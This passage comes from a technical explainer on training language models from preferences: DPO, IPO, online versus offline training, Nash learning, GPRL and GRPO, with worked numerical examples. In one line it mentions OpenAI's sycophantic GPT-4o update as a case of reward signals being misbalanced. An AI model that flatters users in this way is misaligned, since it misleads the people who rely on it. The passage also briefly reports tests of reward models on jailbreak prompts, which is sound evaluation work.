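So a policy implies a reward, which we can read off from how far the policy has raised or lowered each output's probability. The obstacle is Z, a sum over all possible texts. But Z is the same for every output to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. For a chosen output y_w and a rejected output y_l, Z therefore cancels:

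P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( β log( π(y_w)/π₀(y_w) ) − β log( π(y_l)/π₀(y_l) ) )

The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. It is the same loss that trains a reward model, with the model's score replaced by the "implicit reward" β log(π/π₀). Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this replacement does not limit the preferences that can be represented. Any reward function differs from some implicit reward only by a constant for each prompt, which changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy.

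In the toy case of the Australian capital, suppose a person prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney", and β = 0.5. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so the predicted chance of this choice is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then moves the probability of "Canberra" from 0.3 to 0.4 and that of "Sydney" from 0.5 to 0.4. The implicit rewards are 0.5 × log(0.4/0.3) = 0.14 and 0.5 × log(0.4/0.5) = −0.11. Their difference raises the predicted chance of the person's choice to 56%, and the loss falls to 0.57. At the optimum for the grader's original marks, where the two outputs have probabilities 0.68 and 0.15, the implicit rewards differ by exactly 1, as the marks do.

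A gradient step on the loss raises the log-probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one, with equal weight. This weight is β times the probability, under the current implicit reward, that the rejected output is preferred. It starts at 0.5β, is 0.44β after the change above, and approaches zero once the policy ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weighting out, the model could degenerate.

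Training needs only the policy and the frozen reference model. The pairs can come from a public dataset of outputs generated by another model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen outputs so that it more closely resembles the model that generated them.

### The first experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first task, GPT-2 continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier both labelled the pairs and measured the true reward. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. The two methods share an objective, so the gap shows how far PPO fell short of the optimum in practice.

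The second task used Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. When GPT-4 judged instead, the figure was 54% with a prompt that mentioned conciseness and 47% with one that did not, so the prompt determined which method won. On news articles, which neither policy had seen in training, DPO beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

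On Anthropic's dialogue data, DPO performed about as well as using a reward model to pick the best of 128 outputs, with far less computation. The comparison with PPO is weak here because Rafailov and colleagues used a publicly available PPO model and could not find settings at which it beat the base model. That suggests the model was poorly trained more than it suggests a flaw in PPO.

### What the pairs leave undetermined

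The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both the preferred and the rejected outputs become less likely. Suppose training cuts the probability of "Sydney" from 0.5 to 0.05 and that of "Canberra" from 0.3 to 0.2, while the probability of "Canberra, founded in 1788", which gives the wrong date, rises from 0.2 to 0.75. The loss drops from 0.69 to 0.33, although the best answer, "Canberra", is a third less likely than before.

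If each output had its own logit, a gradient step on this pair would always make "Canberra" more likely. But a real model's outputs share weights, so when the chosen and rejected texts have most of their words in common, lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other's too. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement and reproduces it with a single prompt and one-token outputs. When the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, the tokens whose probability rose most were often opposite in meaning to the preferred one.

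*DPO-Shift* (2025) finds displacement on test prompts as well as training prompts, and traces it partly to how developers build their datasets. In UltraFeedback, for example, several language models answer the same prompt and GPT-4 picks the winner, so the chosen and rejected answers can be very similar. The loss function doesn't control where the displaced probability goes. Displacement can be harmless, since that probability may go to outputs better than the chosen one.

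Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an extreme case. The reference model generates two outputs with probability 0.5 each and never generates a third, and the dataset holds one pair, in which the first output beats the second. A policy that generates the third output 90% of the time and the first 10% of the time minimises the DPO loss. PPO would never converge to this policy, because it applies the KL penalty to whatever the policy generates, and the penalty for the third output would be infinite. DPO's formula is derived from the same penalty, but during training the penalty acts only through the outputs in the dataset.

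Another fault appears when every judge prefers A to B. The Bradley–Terry loss then sets no limit on the gap between their scores, which in DPO come from the policy's own probabilities. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the optimum then gives B zero probability, however large β is. Small samples make this common. If 80% of people prefer A, three judges will all choose A about half the time. At β = 0.5, fitting the true preference multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by 16, but fitting the unanimous sample multiplies it without limit. Most datasets have only one judgement per pair, so every preference in them appears unanimous.

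A separate reward model has the same problem in theory. In practice, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue, developers regularise it and never fit it perfectly, which keeps its scores finite and leaves the KL penalty some force. DPO loses this accidental protection. They propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which maximises the probability of winning a comparison, where RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds. Log-odds grow without bound as a probability nears 1, while the probability itself stops there. The resulting loss for one pair is

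( log( π(y_w)/π₀(y_w) ) − log( π(y_l)/π₀(y_l) ) − 1/(2β) )²

which sets a fixed target for the gap and penalises overshooting it. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the ratio of "Canberra" to "Sydney" by 2.7, from 0.6 to about 1.6, and stops. The fixed margin has a cost, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows. If the reference model had made the wrong answer 20 times as likely as the right one, a policy with zero IPO loss would still make it 7 times as likely. IPO also does nothing about outputs outside the dataset. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that a policy can fit the IPO loss perfectly and still be arbitrarily far from the reference model, by the same route as in Xu and colleagues' example.

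Finally, a fixed set of pairs goes stale as the policy changes, as the early clips did for Christiano and colleagues' Pong player.

### The dispute over on-policy training

These faults would matter little if DPO worked as well as PPO. *Generalized Preference Optimization* argues that offline methods such as DPO and IPO are practical because they avoid compute-intensive sampling, need no reward model, and turn the whole task into supervised learning. There is also a theoretical reason to expect DPO to match PPO. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that acts in the world receives true rewards that a fixed dataset lacks. PPO instead trains a language model on scores from a reward model, whose only information about preferences comes from the same comparisons that DPO uses.

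Xu and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on dialogue, safety and programming. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, GPT-4 rated PPO's output better in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with the rest ties. They also tried iterative DPO, in which the policy generates new outputs, a reward model labels them, DPO trains the policy on the new pairs, and the cycle repeats. PPO's lead over this version was narrower, 36% to 28%.

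The gaps were much larger on programming problems. The table gives the share of problems solved, with five attempts per problem on APPS and ten submissions per problem on CodeContests. For CodeContests, the program uses the public tests to select the ten submissions from 1,000 attempts.

| Benchmark and model size | Supervised | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, 34 billion | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |
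| APPS introductory, 34 billion | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS competition, 34 billion | 3.9% | – | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| APPS introductory, 7 billion | 30.0% | – | 20.9% | 29.4% |

DPO scored zero because the model had begun to write meaningless code, a worse failure than slow learning. But the two runs differed in more than the algorithm. PPO was rewarded according to the test results for its own programs, while DPO on CodeContests learned from correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset. PPO also needed a lot of tuning. With a small batch and no advantage normalisation, it lowered the 34-billion-parameter model's score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. The benchmarks on which DPO had looked better may well have used similarly poorly tuned PPO.

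Xu and colleagues' safety experiment shows the role of the data more clearly. After DPO, a model whose earlier training data did not resemble the pairs gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning that model on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised the figure to 71.8%, and four rounds of iterative DPO raised it to 99.9%. PPO also exceeded 99%, and its answers scored much higher for helpfulness.

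In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) removed the difference in algorithms by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. The offline policy learned from a fixed set of pairs. The online policy learned from pairs of its own current outputs, labelled by a preference model trained on the fixed set. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a large gold model stood in for the human judges, and they compared the policies at equal KL divergence. The policies had 770 million parameters. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, which should have favoured the offline side.

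Both kinds of policy improved and then got worse as KL divergence grew. The online policies reached a higher peak on all four datasets, by a clear margin on summarisation and helpfulness and a smaller one on harmlessness and general chat. Larger policies, up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap but did not reliably close it.

To find the cause, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained an offline policy on the result. This policy saw the same outputs with the same labels, yet on most datasets it did little better than the ordinary offline one. Light shuffling did no harm, so the pairs needed to be only roughly current. When both outputs in each pair came from a finished online policy, the offline policy barely improved on its starting point, even though the online policy wrote very well. It helped to draw at least one output in each pair from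 the starting model, so that the first updates concerned text the policy was likely to write.

Used as classifiers, the offline policies also ranked 60–70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while the online policies scored below 50% but wrote better outputs. In every run the dataset's winning outputs lost probability, most sharply in the offline runs. This fits likelihood displacement and suggests that the form of the loss contributes to the gap. With a simpler loss that fine-tunes only on the winner of each pair, training on the shuffled data worked about as well as online training.

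### Why a judge may be easier to train than a writer

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* begins by arguing that the gap should not exist, because neither passing comparisons through a reward model nor sampling from the policy can add information about people's preferences. The reward model can also lose some of that information. The paper proves that RLHF and DPO have the same solutions if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and the optimiser is perfect.

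The experiments contradict this. GPT-4o preferred the summaries of a supervised 1.4-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 26.2% of the time. DPO raised this win rate to 49.7%, and a second pass over the data raised it to 52.2%. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same human comparisons ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. Training on these pairs with the same DPO loss gave 56.1% when it started from the supervised model and 59.3% when it started from the DPO model. With 2.8 billion parameters, DPO reached 54.9% and online DPO up to 60.8%. A reward model could therefore improve a policy that had already been trained on the same comparisons.

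The paper's explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If people mostly prefer summaries that state the post's main problem, a reward model has to learn to check for it, while a policy has to learn which words to write, one after another, for every post. Neural networks usually need less data to learn simpler functions, even when the network is large enough to represent complicated ones. The reward model therefore tends to be a simple function that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that is optimal for it. DPO has to choose among all policies that fit the pairs, including those that aren't optimal for any simple reward model. Training a reward model first therefore rules out many bad policies, even though it adds no information.

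Some direct evidence comes from a test in which the researchers used reward models to pick the best of up to 25 summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of the same size, and a larger one brought no clear gain. Tang and colleagues had also found that preference models ranked pairs more accurately than offline policies of the same size.

The explanation also predicts that online training stops helping when judging is as hard as writing. One test used two-word summaries, which leave little writing to learn. DPO reached a win rate of 21.9% and online DPO 23.2%. In the other test, the score was a summary's overlap with a hidden human-written one, measured by a version of ROUGE. A model that could judge by that standard would have to know the hidden text, so it could simply write it. DPO scored 0.354 and online DPO 0.352.

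Both predictions held, but each test has another possible explanation. There are few possible two-word summaries, so a fixed dataset covers them better and the policy has less room to drift into text nobody compared. A reward model that cannot see the hidden summary is probably a poor one, and it should not help any policy, however hard judging is relative to writing. The paper reports experiments against several rival explanations, including better coverage and the value of fresh samples in themselves, but acknowledges that they cannot conclusively rule them out.

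Tang and colleagues' shuffled data is harder to explain by the simplicity of judging. A learned judge had already labeled those pairs, so if that simplicity were the whole explanation, an offline policy should have gained much more from them. The most plausible reading of both papers is that a learned judge supplies good labels and that the policy can use them best on outputs it currently tends to write. All of this evidence comes from fairly small models with other models as judges, so it gives little indication of how large the gap is at the scale of current systems.

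### Between online and offline

Online DPO makes it hard to draw a line between offline and online methods. It keeps DPO's loss, and its outputs need not be newly generated at every step. In the experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, the policy generated them in one batch before training. Tang and colleagues note that an offline algorithm whose dataset is repeatedly updated is in effect online. Online DPO still avoids PPO's value network, but it brings back the reward model and sampling from the policy, and so loses most of the simplicity that made DPO attractive.

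Some researchers have instead tried to repair the offline method. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, remove its need for pairs. DPO uses pairs to cancel Z, but when both outputs in a pair are better than what the policy writes, training still makes one of them less likely. Their method, QRPO, replaces an output's reward with the share of the reference model's outputs that score no higher. The reference model's rewards are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z is β(e^(1/β) − 1). This lets the policy learn from one scored output at a time, without new sampling during training.

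On LeetCode programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model passed 20.9% of tests on average before this training, 30.2% after DPO and 32.7% after QRPO, with reported uncertainties of 1.4 points for DPO and 1.0 for QRPO. DPO's 9-point gain shows that the collapse on CodeContests was not inevitable for code. QRPO also needs a trustworthy score for each output, which a test suite provides but a single human choice between two poems does not.

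Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, address the outputs that the pairs don't cover. Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate subsets, trains a policy on each with a loss like DPO's, and combines the policies by a worst-case rule that favours outputs on which they agree. An output that one policy has made likely by accident gets little support from the others. Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee for PEPO that requires the data to cover only what one good policy would write, whereas guarantees for DPO require coverage of every policy that training might produce. The proof is for the tabular case, in which each output has its own adjustable probability, as in the toy example. That case leaves out shared weights, the main cause of likelihood displacement in real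 models.

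## 2023–2026: Preferences that a single score cannot represent

Nearly all the methods so far, with or without a separate reward model, assume that each output has a score and that the output with the higher score usually wins. People's choices may not fit this assumption. Suppose a judge rates each of three answers from 1 to 3 on three qualities, and prefers whichever of any two answers is rated higher on more qualities.

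| Output | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose a judge compares outputs on accuracy, brevity and clarity, and always prefers the one that is better on at least two of the three. Output A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If each pair appears equally often in the data, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three outputs the same score, because each wins half of its comparisons. The loss stays at 0.69 per comparison, the same as for guessing at random. The policy then receives the same reward for all three outputs, so it learns nothing from the judge's preferences, even though the judge had a clear preference in every pair.

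Uneven data makes this worse, because the ranking then depends entirely on how often the developer showed the judge each pair. If the judge compares A with B twice as often as either of the other pairs, the fitted scores are 0.42 for A, 0 for C and −0.42 for B. A policy trained on these scores moves towards A, although the judge always prefers C to A.

The cycle appears because this judge counts the qualities on which an output wins and ignores by how much it wins. A judge who used a weighted sum of the marks would give each output a single score, which rules out cycles even with several qualities. With equal weights, each output's marks add up to 6, so that judge would be indifferent between the three.

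### Judges who disagree

The same table can come from three readers who are each consistent. One cares only about accuracy and ranks the outputs A, B, C. Another cares about clarity and ranks them B, C, A, and the third cares about brevity and ranks them C, A, B. Pooling their choices gives the same cycle, with each winner preferred by two of the three readers. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox.

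Pooling can also mislead without a cycle. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the judge is. They prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks outputs by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory: the average probability that an output beats the others. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, every output a satisfies

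Σ σ(s_a − s_b) = Σ P(a beats b)

where both sums run over the other outputs b. The predicted number of wins must equal the actual number, so an output that wins more often needs a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and a reward model that can give any output any score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' choices. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers an answer's value by 1 point for 80% of customers and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. The average value rises by 3.2 points, but four comparisons in five favour leaving the grant out. The reward model scores the answer without it 1.39 higher, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy multiplies that answer's odds by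 about a million, so students who need the grant almost never hear of it. If the prompts stated the family's income, the reward model could learn to score the two cases differently.

In another of their examples, the majority is right about every pair, preferring the output with the higher average value, but the reward model still gets the order wrong.

| Output | Value to different people | Average value | Chance of beating a | Chance of beating b | Chance of beating c | Borda count |
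|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 6 | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| b | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 40% | – | 90% | 0.60 |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2 | 40% | 10% | – | 0.33 |

The Borda counts here include a half for each output's comparison with itself. Output b gets the highest score because it beats c so reliably. Without c in the data, output a would come first.

No other way of fitting scores can fully solve this. If half the judges prefer b to a and half prefer a to b, the comparisons are the same whether b's supporters care much more than its opponents or much less. Ratings would record how strongly people feel only if everyone used the scale in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. However, they prove that the reward model ranks outputs by average value if people's departures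 from the average follow the same distribution for every output and are independent across outputs. Pooling is therefore fairly safe when disagreement resembles random noise, but unsafe when a particular group cares about a particular kind of answer.

### How much average value can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how bad the result can be. In its model, each person gives every output a value u between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability σ(k(u(x) − u(y))). The constant k measures how reliably people choose what they value more. At k = 5, someone who values x at 1 and y at 0 chooses x 99.3% of the time. A training method's distortion is the highest average value any permitted policy could reach, divided by the average value of the policy the method produces, for the population that makes this ratio largest. A perfect method has a distortion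 of 1.

Some distortion is unavoidable if each person supplies only one comparison. At k = 5, suppose 20% of people value output A at 1 and all other outputs at 0, while 80% value A at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses A, and the majority chooses against it 62% of the time, so A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, as does every other output. Nothing in the data distinguishes A from the rest, although its average value is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but because the logistic curve flattens out, the minority's choices are only about four times as far from 50%.

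Taken to its limit, this argument gives a minimum distortion of

(k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

which is 2.5 at k = 5 and 5 at k = 10. More reliable choices make the worst case worse, because someone who always picks the better output reveals nothing about how much better it is.

For RLHF without a KL constraint, the worst case grows at least in proportion to k and never exceeds the square of this minimum, which is 6.4 at k = 5. With a KL constraint, it can grow exponentially. Gölz and colleagues' proof uses three outputs, a, b and c. In a version with k = 5, 97% of people value a at 0.2, b at 0 and c at 1, while 3% value b at 1 and the others at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, which beats a 96.8% of the time and b 96.4% of the time, so the reward model scores b slightly above a. If the reference model almost never writes c, the KL constraint prevents the policy from writing c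 often, and the policy has to choose between a and b. It chooses b, which has an average value of 0.03, over a, which has an average value of 0.19, even though 71% of people would prefer a in a direct comparison.

DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. The exponential result requires the compared responses to differ greatly from what the reference model writes, which is more likely when they come from a public dataset of other models' outputs than from the developer's own model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the responses come from the reference model itself. All these figures are worst cases and give little indication of the loss in an ordinary training run.

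### Making the comparison the objective

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the score with a preference model that reads two outputs together and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with first studying this form of the problem. With enough data, the model's prediction doesn't depend on how often each pair appeared, because the model can fit each pair separately.

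Training then becomes a game. Two players each choose a policy, each policy writes an output, and a player's payoff is the probability that their output wins. The goal is the policy

π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π beats π′)

which does as well as possible against its strongest opponent. Since both players have the same options, π* wins at least half the time against any opponent. This is a Nash equilibrium: neither player can gain by switching to another policy.

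For the cycle of A, B and C, let the policy write them with probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C, and count a tie as half a win. Its chance of winning is

- against A: p_A/2 + p_C
- against B: p_B/2 + p_A
- against C: p_C/2 + p_B

The three win rates always add up to 1.5, so if one is below a half, another must be above it. All three equal a half only when the policy writes each response with probability 1/3, as in rock, paper, scissors. A policy that writes only A would lose every time to one that writes only C.

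Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture reflects a divided population better than a single answer does, and that it changes smoothly as the population changes. Suppose 34% of readers care about accuracy, 33% about clarity and 33% about brevity. A has the highest Borda count, so a policy that only maximises the learned reward always writes A, although 66% of readers prefer C to A. If one reader in a hundred moves from accuracy to clarity, this policy switches entirely to B. The equilibrium moves only from 34% A, 32% B and 34% C to 34% A, 34% B and 32% C. But a KL penalty removes much of this contrast. The reward model's scores for A and C differ by about 0.03, so at β = 0.1 the optimal policy's ratio of A to C is only 1.3 times the reference policy's.

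Nash learning doesn't protect minorities in general. In the Pell Grant example, the answer that leaves out the grant wins 80% of the time against the only alternative, so the equilibrium always leaves it out. Nash learning does choose output a in the table of averages above, because a beats both b and c. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning attains the minimum distortion, with or without a KL constraint and however the developer samples the pairs. Its policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average value, so its average value cannot be too far below the highest.

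### The training update

To train the policy, the program draws one output y from it and another, y′, from an opponent. The preference model supplies the reward, and the gradient is

∇log π(y) × [ P(y beats y′) − 1/2 − β log( π(y)/π₀(y) ) ]

This is the ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty and a baseline of one half, so it needs no value network, but an output's reward now depends on the opponent's output.

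In self-play, the opponent is the current policy. If it writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they win 55%, 35% and 60% of their comparisons with its own outputs. C has the highest win rate because A is common, so C becomes more likely. Once C has become common, B starts to win, and the policy can keep circling instead of settling at one third each. Munos and colleagues' method, Nash-MD, uses an opponent that is a mixture of the current policy and the reference model, with probabilities proportional to

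π(y)^(1−m) × π₀(y)^m

where m lies between 0 and 1. For a policy with a separately adjustable probability for each output, they prove that a version of this method converges to the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty, and that the remaining divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that simple self-play, which is equivalent to an online version of IPO, can also converge when the policy's outputs share parameters. Because the analysis suggests that self-play's stability may be limited, the paper proposes Nash Prox, which embeds the self-play updates in a more stable iterative scheme.

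Munos and colleagues tested their method on Reddit summaries, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. With m = 0.125, Nash-MD's summaries beat those of an RLHF policy 59.8% of the time, while self-play's beat them 48.9% of the time. Training only against the reference model (m = 1) produced a policy that beat that model 94.3% of the time but the RLHF policy only 14.8%, which suggests that learning to beat one fixed opponent does not reliably teach a model to write good summaries. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison with RLHF isn't a fair test, because the two methods relied on different learned models and they did little tuning.

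### General Preference Reinforcement Learning

A preference model that reads two outputs at once needs a separate evaluation for every pair. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, use an earlier design, the General Preference Model (GPM), which reads each output once and turns it into a list of coordinates. The coordinates come in pairs, so each output has a position in several planes. In a plane where outputs y and y′ have coordinates (v₁, v₂) and (w₁, w₂), the score of y against y′ is

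v₂w₁ − v₁w₂

Swapping the outputs reverses the sign of the score. If the three outputs of the cycle sit 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, each scores 0.87 against the one it beats and −0.87 against the one it loses to, so one plane is enough to represent a cycle. The model takes a weighted sum of the scores from all the planes, and the logistic function turns the total into a probability.

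The training method, GPRL, builds on GRPO, which uses the mean reward of a group of outputs as the baseline. For each prompt, the policy generates eight outputs. In each of three planes, GPRL averages each output's scores against the other seven, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. An output's advantage is the sum of these rescaled scores over the three planes. Without separate rescaling, a plane with large scores, perhaps one that tracks length, could dominate the sum. GPRL also monitors each plane's share of the variation in scores. If the shares move too far from their starting values, it reduces the weight of the planes whose shares have grown and strengthens the KL penalty.

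Umer and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained an ordinary reward model and a GPM on the same comparisons. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo judges each policy's answers against its own. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, and SPPO is a self-play method that works in rounds.

| Method | Learned model (8 billion parameters) | Win rate, corrected for length | Average length |
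|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 40.3% | 1,837 |
| SimPO | none | 44.7% | 1,825 |
| SPPO | Bradley–Terry | 42.6% | 1,948 |
| SPPO | GPM | 39.5% | 2,385 |
| GRPO | Bradley–Terry | 41.9% | 1,893 |
| GPRL | GPM | 56.5% | 1,600 |

GPRL also led on three other benchmarks, by smaller margins. On WildBench, for example, it scored 38.0 out of 100 and GRPO scored 35.4. The richer preference model did not help by itself, since SPPO did worse with it after the correction for length. GPRL scored 44.2% with one plane and 55.7% with six. Rescaling all the planes together lowered the result to 52.3%, and switching off the monitor lowered it to 52.8%. When training ran for five passes over the prompts instead of three, the policy scored 47.8% without the monitor and 56.5% with it.

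These results are good evidence for the combined method, but weak evidence that cycles were the problem. In a group containing A, B and C once each, every output's average score is zero, so GPRL gives them all the same advantage, as a single score would. The gain may come mostly from keeping several aspects of quality on a comparable scale. Umer and colleagues didn't test this by comparing GPRL with three ordinary reward models rescaled in the same way. They prove that GPRL rejects a policy that improves one aspect but worsens the others if the weighted losses exceed the weighted gain, but any weighted sum would do the same. All the scores come from automated judges, and the learned models were trained on a single collection of comparisons.

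### The case for a single score

The argument from cycles rests mainly on constructed examples. Munos and colleagues note that researchers have long disputed whether individuals have cyclic preferences, and they rely more on the fact that groups can have them. The usual data make it hard to establish how often cycles occur with real outputs, because a dataset with one comparison per prompt can't contain a cycle, and neither can a labeller's single ranking of nine outputs, as in InstructGPT's training.

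Even a dataset with all three pairs needs many judgements of each to show that preferences are cyclic. If judges chose at random, one judgement of each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time. Suppose instead that A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C 69% of the time. These preferences fit Bradley–Terry, but one judgement of each pair would still produce an apparent cycle 22% of the time.

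Single scores also predict choices fairly well. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which implies that a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would match an individual labeller between 73% and 84% of the time. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of choices by labellers whose comparisons were not used in training. Cyclic preferences could account for the remaining gap, but so could ordinary fitting errors.

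A developer who knows the qualities in advance can train a separate reward model for each. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this for helpfulness and harmlessness, using Bai and colleagues' comparisons. They tested the reward models on ordinary helpfulness comparisons and on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

| Training comparisons | Agreement with people's choices on helpfulness | Preferred the harmful response to a jailbreak |
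|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both | 68.2% | 25.1% |

Each specialised model judged the quality it was trained on, helpfulness or harmlessness, better than the combined model did. But Siththaranjan and colleagues had deliberately made the combined model's task harder. In the original data, the prompt showed which quality to judge, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the comparisons by the opposite standard. A single score can therefore handle two goals when the prompt shows which one applies.

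A developer who uses separate reward models must still combine their scores to reach one decision. A weighted sum turns them back into a single score, and someone has to choose the weights, which overall comparisons were supposed to avoid. Umer and colleagues object that a policy can exploit such a sum like any other reward. The balance between signals can also go wrong, as it apparently did in OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. Still, separate scores let the developer see which one is rising and change its weight without collecting new comparisons.

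If nobody recorded which standard each judge applied, training separately on each standard isn't possible. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train a reward model that gives each output a distribution of scores. One version predicts a mean and a variance, which amounts to Thurstone's model without the assumption that impressions vary equally for every item. A helpful but harmful response gets a high mean and a wide spread, because the judges' standards conflict. Another version assigns probabilities to ten possible scores. Ranking responses by the bottom 1% of this distribution, instead of by the mean, reduced the preference for harmful responses from 32.1% to 13.4% and left agreement on helpfulness unchanged at 66.2%. The experiment only scored existing responses, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would persist when a policy is trained to maximise these scores.

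## 2024–2026: Rewards from fixed correct answers

The answer to 17 × 24 is 408 whoever is judging, and a few lines of code can check it. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training on such checks. RLVR keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a function that compares the output with a known answer, or tests whether it follows an instruction that a program can verify, such as a word limit. Other researchers had already trained models this way on mathematics alone. The Tülu team extended the method to several kinds of task and ran it with PPO, as a stage after training on preferences. Scores improved on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and held steady on other tasks.

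### The GRPO update

The Chinese company DeepSeek proposed a way to do without PPO's value network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes a group of G outputs for the same question, and the grader gives each a reward. The advantage of output i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and every token in that output receives the same advantage. The optimiser then maximises PPO's clipped quantity, min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), averaged over the tokens of each output and then over the group, minus a KL penalty.

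Suppose the policy answers 17 × 24 four times, with 408, 398, 418 and 408, and receives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. With ε = 0.2, the objective improves as each token in the correct outputs becomes more likely, up to 1.2 times its probability when sampled, and as each token in the wrong outputs becomes less likely, down to 0.8 times. If a correct and a wrong output of equal length begin with the same words, the updates to those words cancel at the first step, so the net change falls on the words after the two outputs diverge.

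If only the first answer had been correct, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct answer would have an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. In a group of 16, a single correct answer gets an advantage of +3.87, so GRPO reinforces a rare success strongly.

When all four answers are correct, every reward equals the mean and every difference is zero. The same happens when all four are wrong. The formula then divides zero by zero, which programs avoid by adding a small constant to the standard deviation, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes. All the advantages are zero, and the group teaches the policy nothing about the question. If the policy gets a question right with probability p, the chance of such a group is

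p^G + (1 − p)^G

If the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 answers is all right or all wrong is about 1 in 33,000 at p = 0.5, but 19% at p = 0.9 and 85% at p = 0.99 or p = 0.01. A question is therefore most useful while the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Questions far beyond the policy's ability contribute nothing, and others stop contributing as the policy masters them during training.

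GRPO also handles the KL penalty differently. PPO subtracts a charge from each token's reward, whereas GRPO puts the penalty directly in the objective, so it doesn't affect the advantages. If u is a token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy, the charge is β times

u − log u − 1

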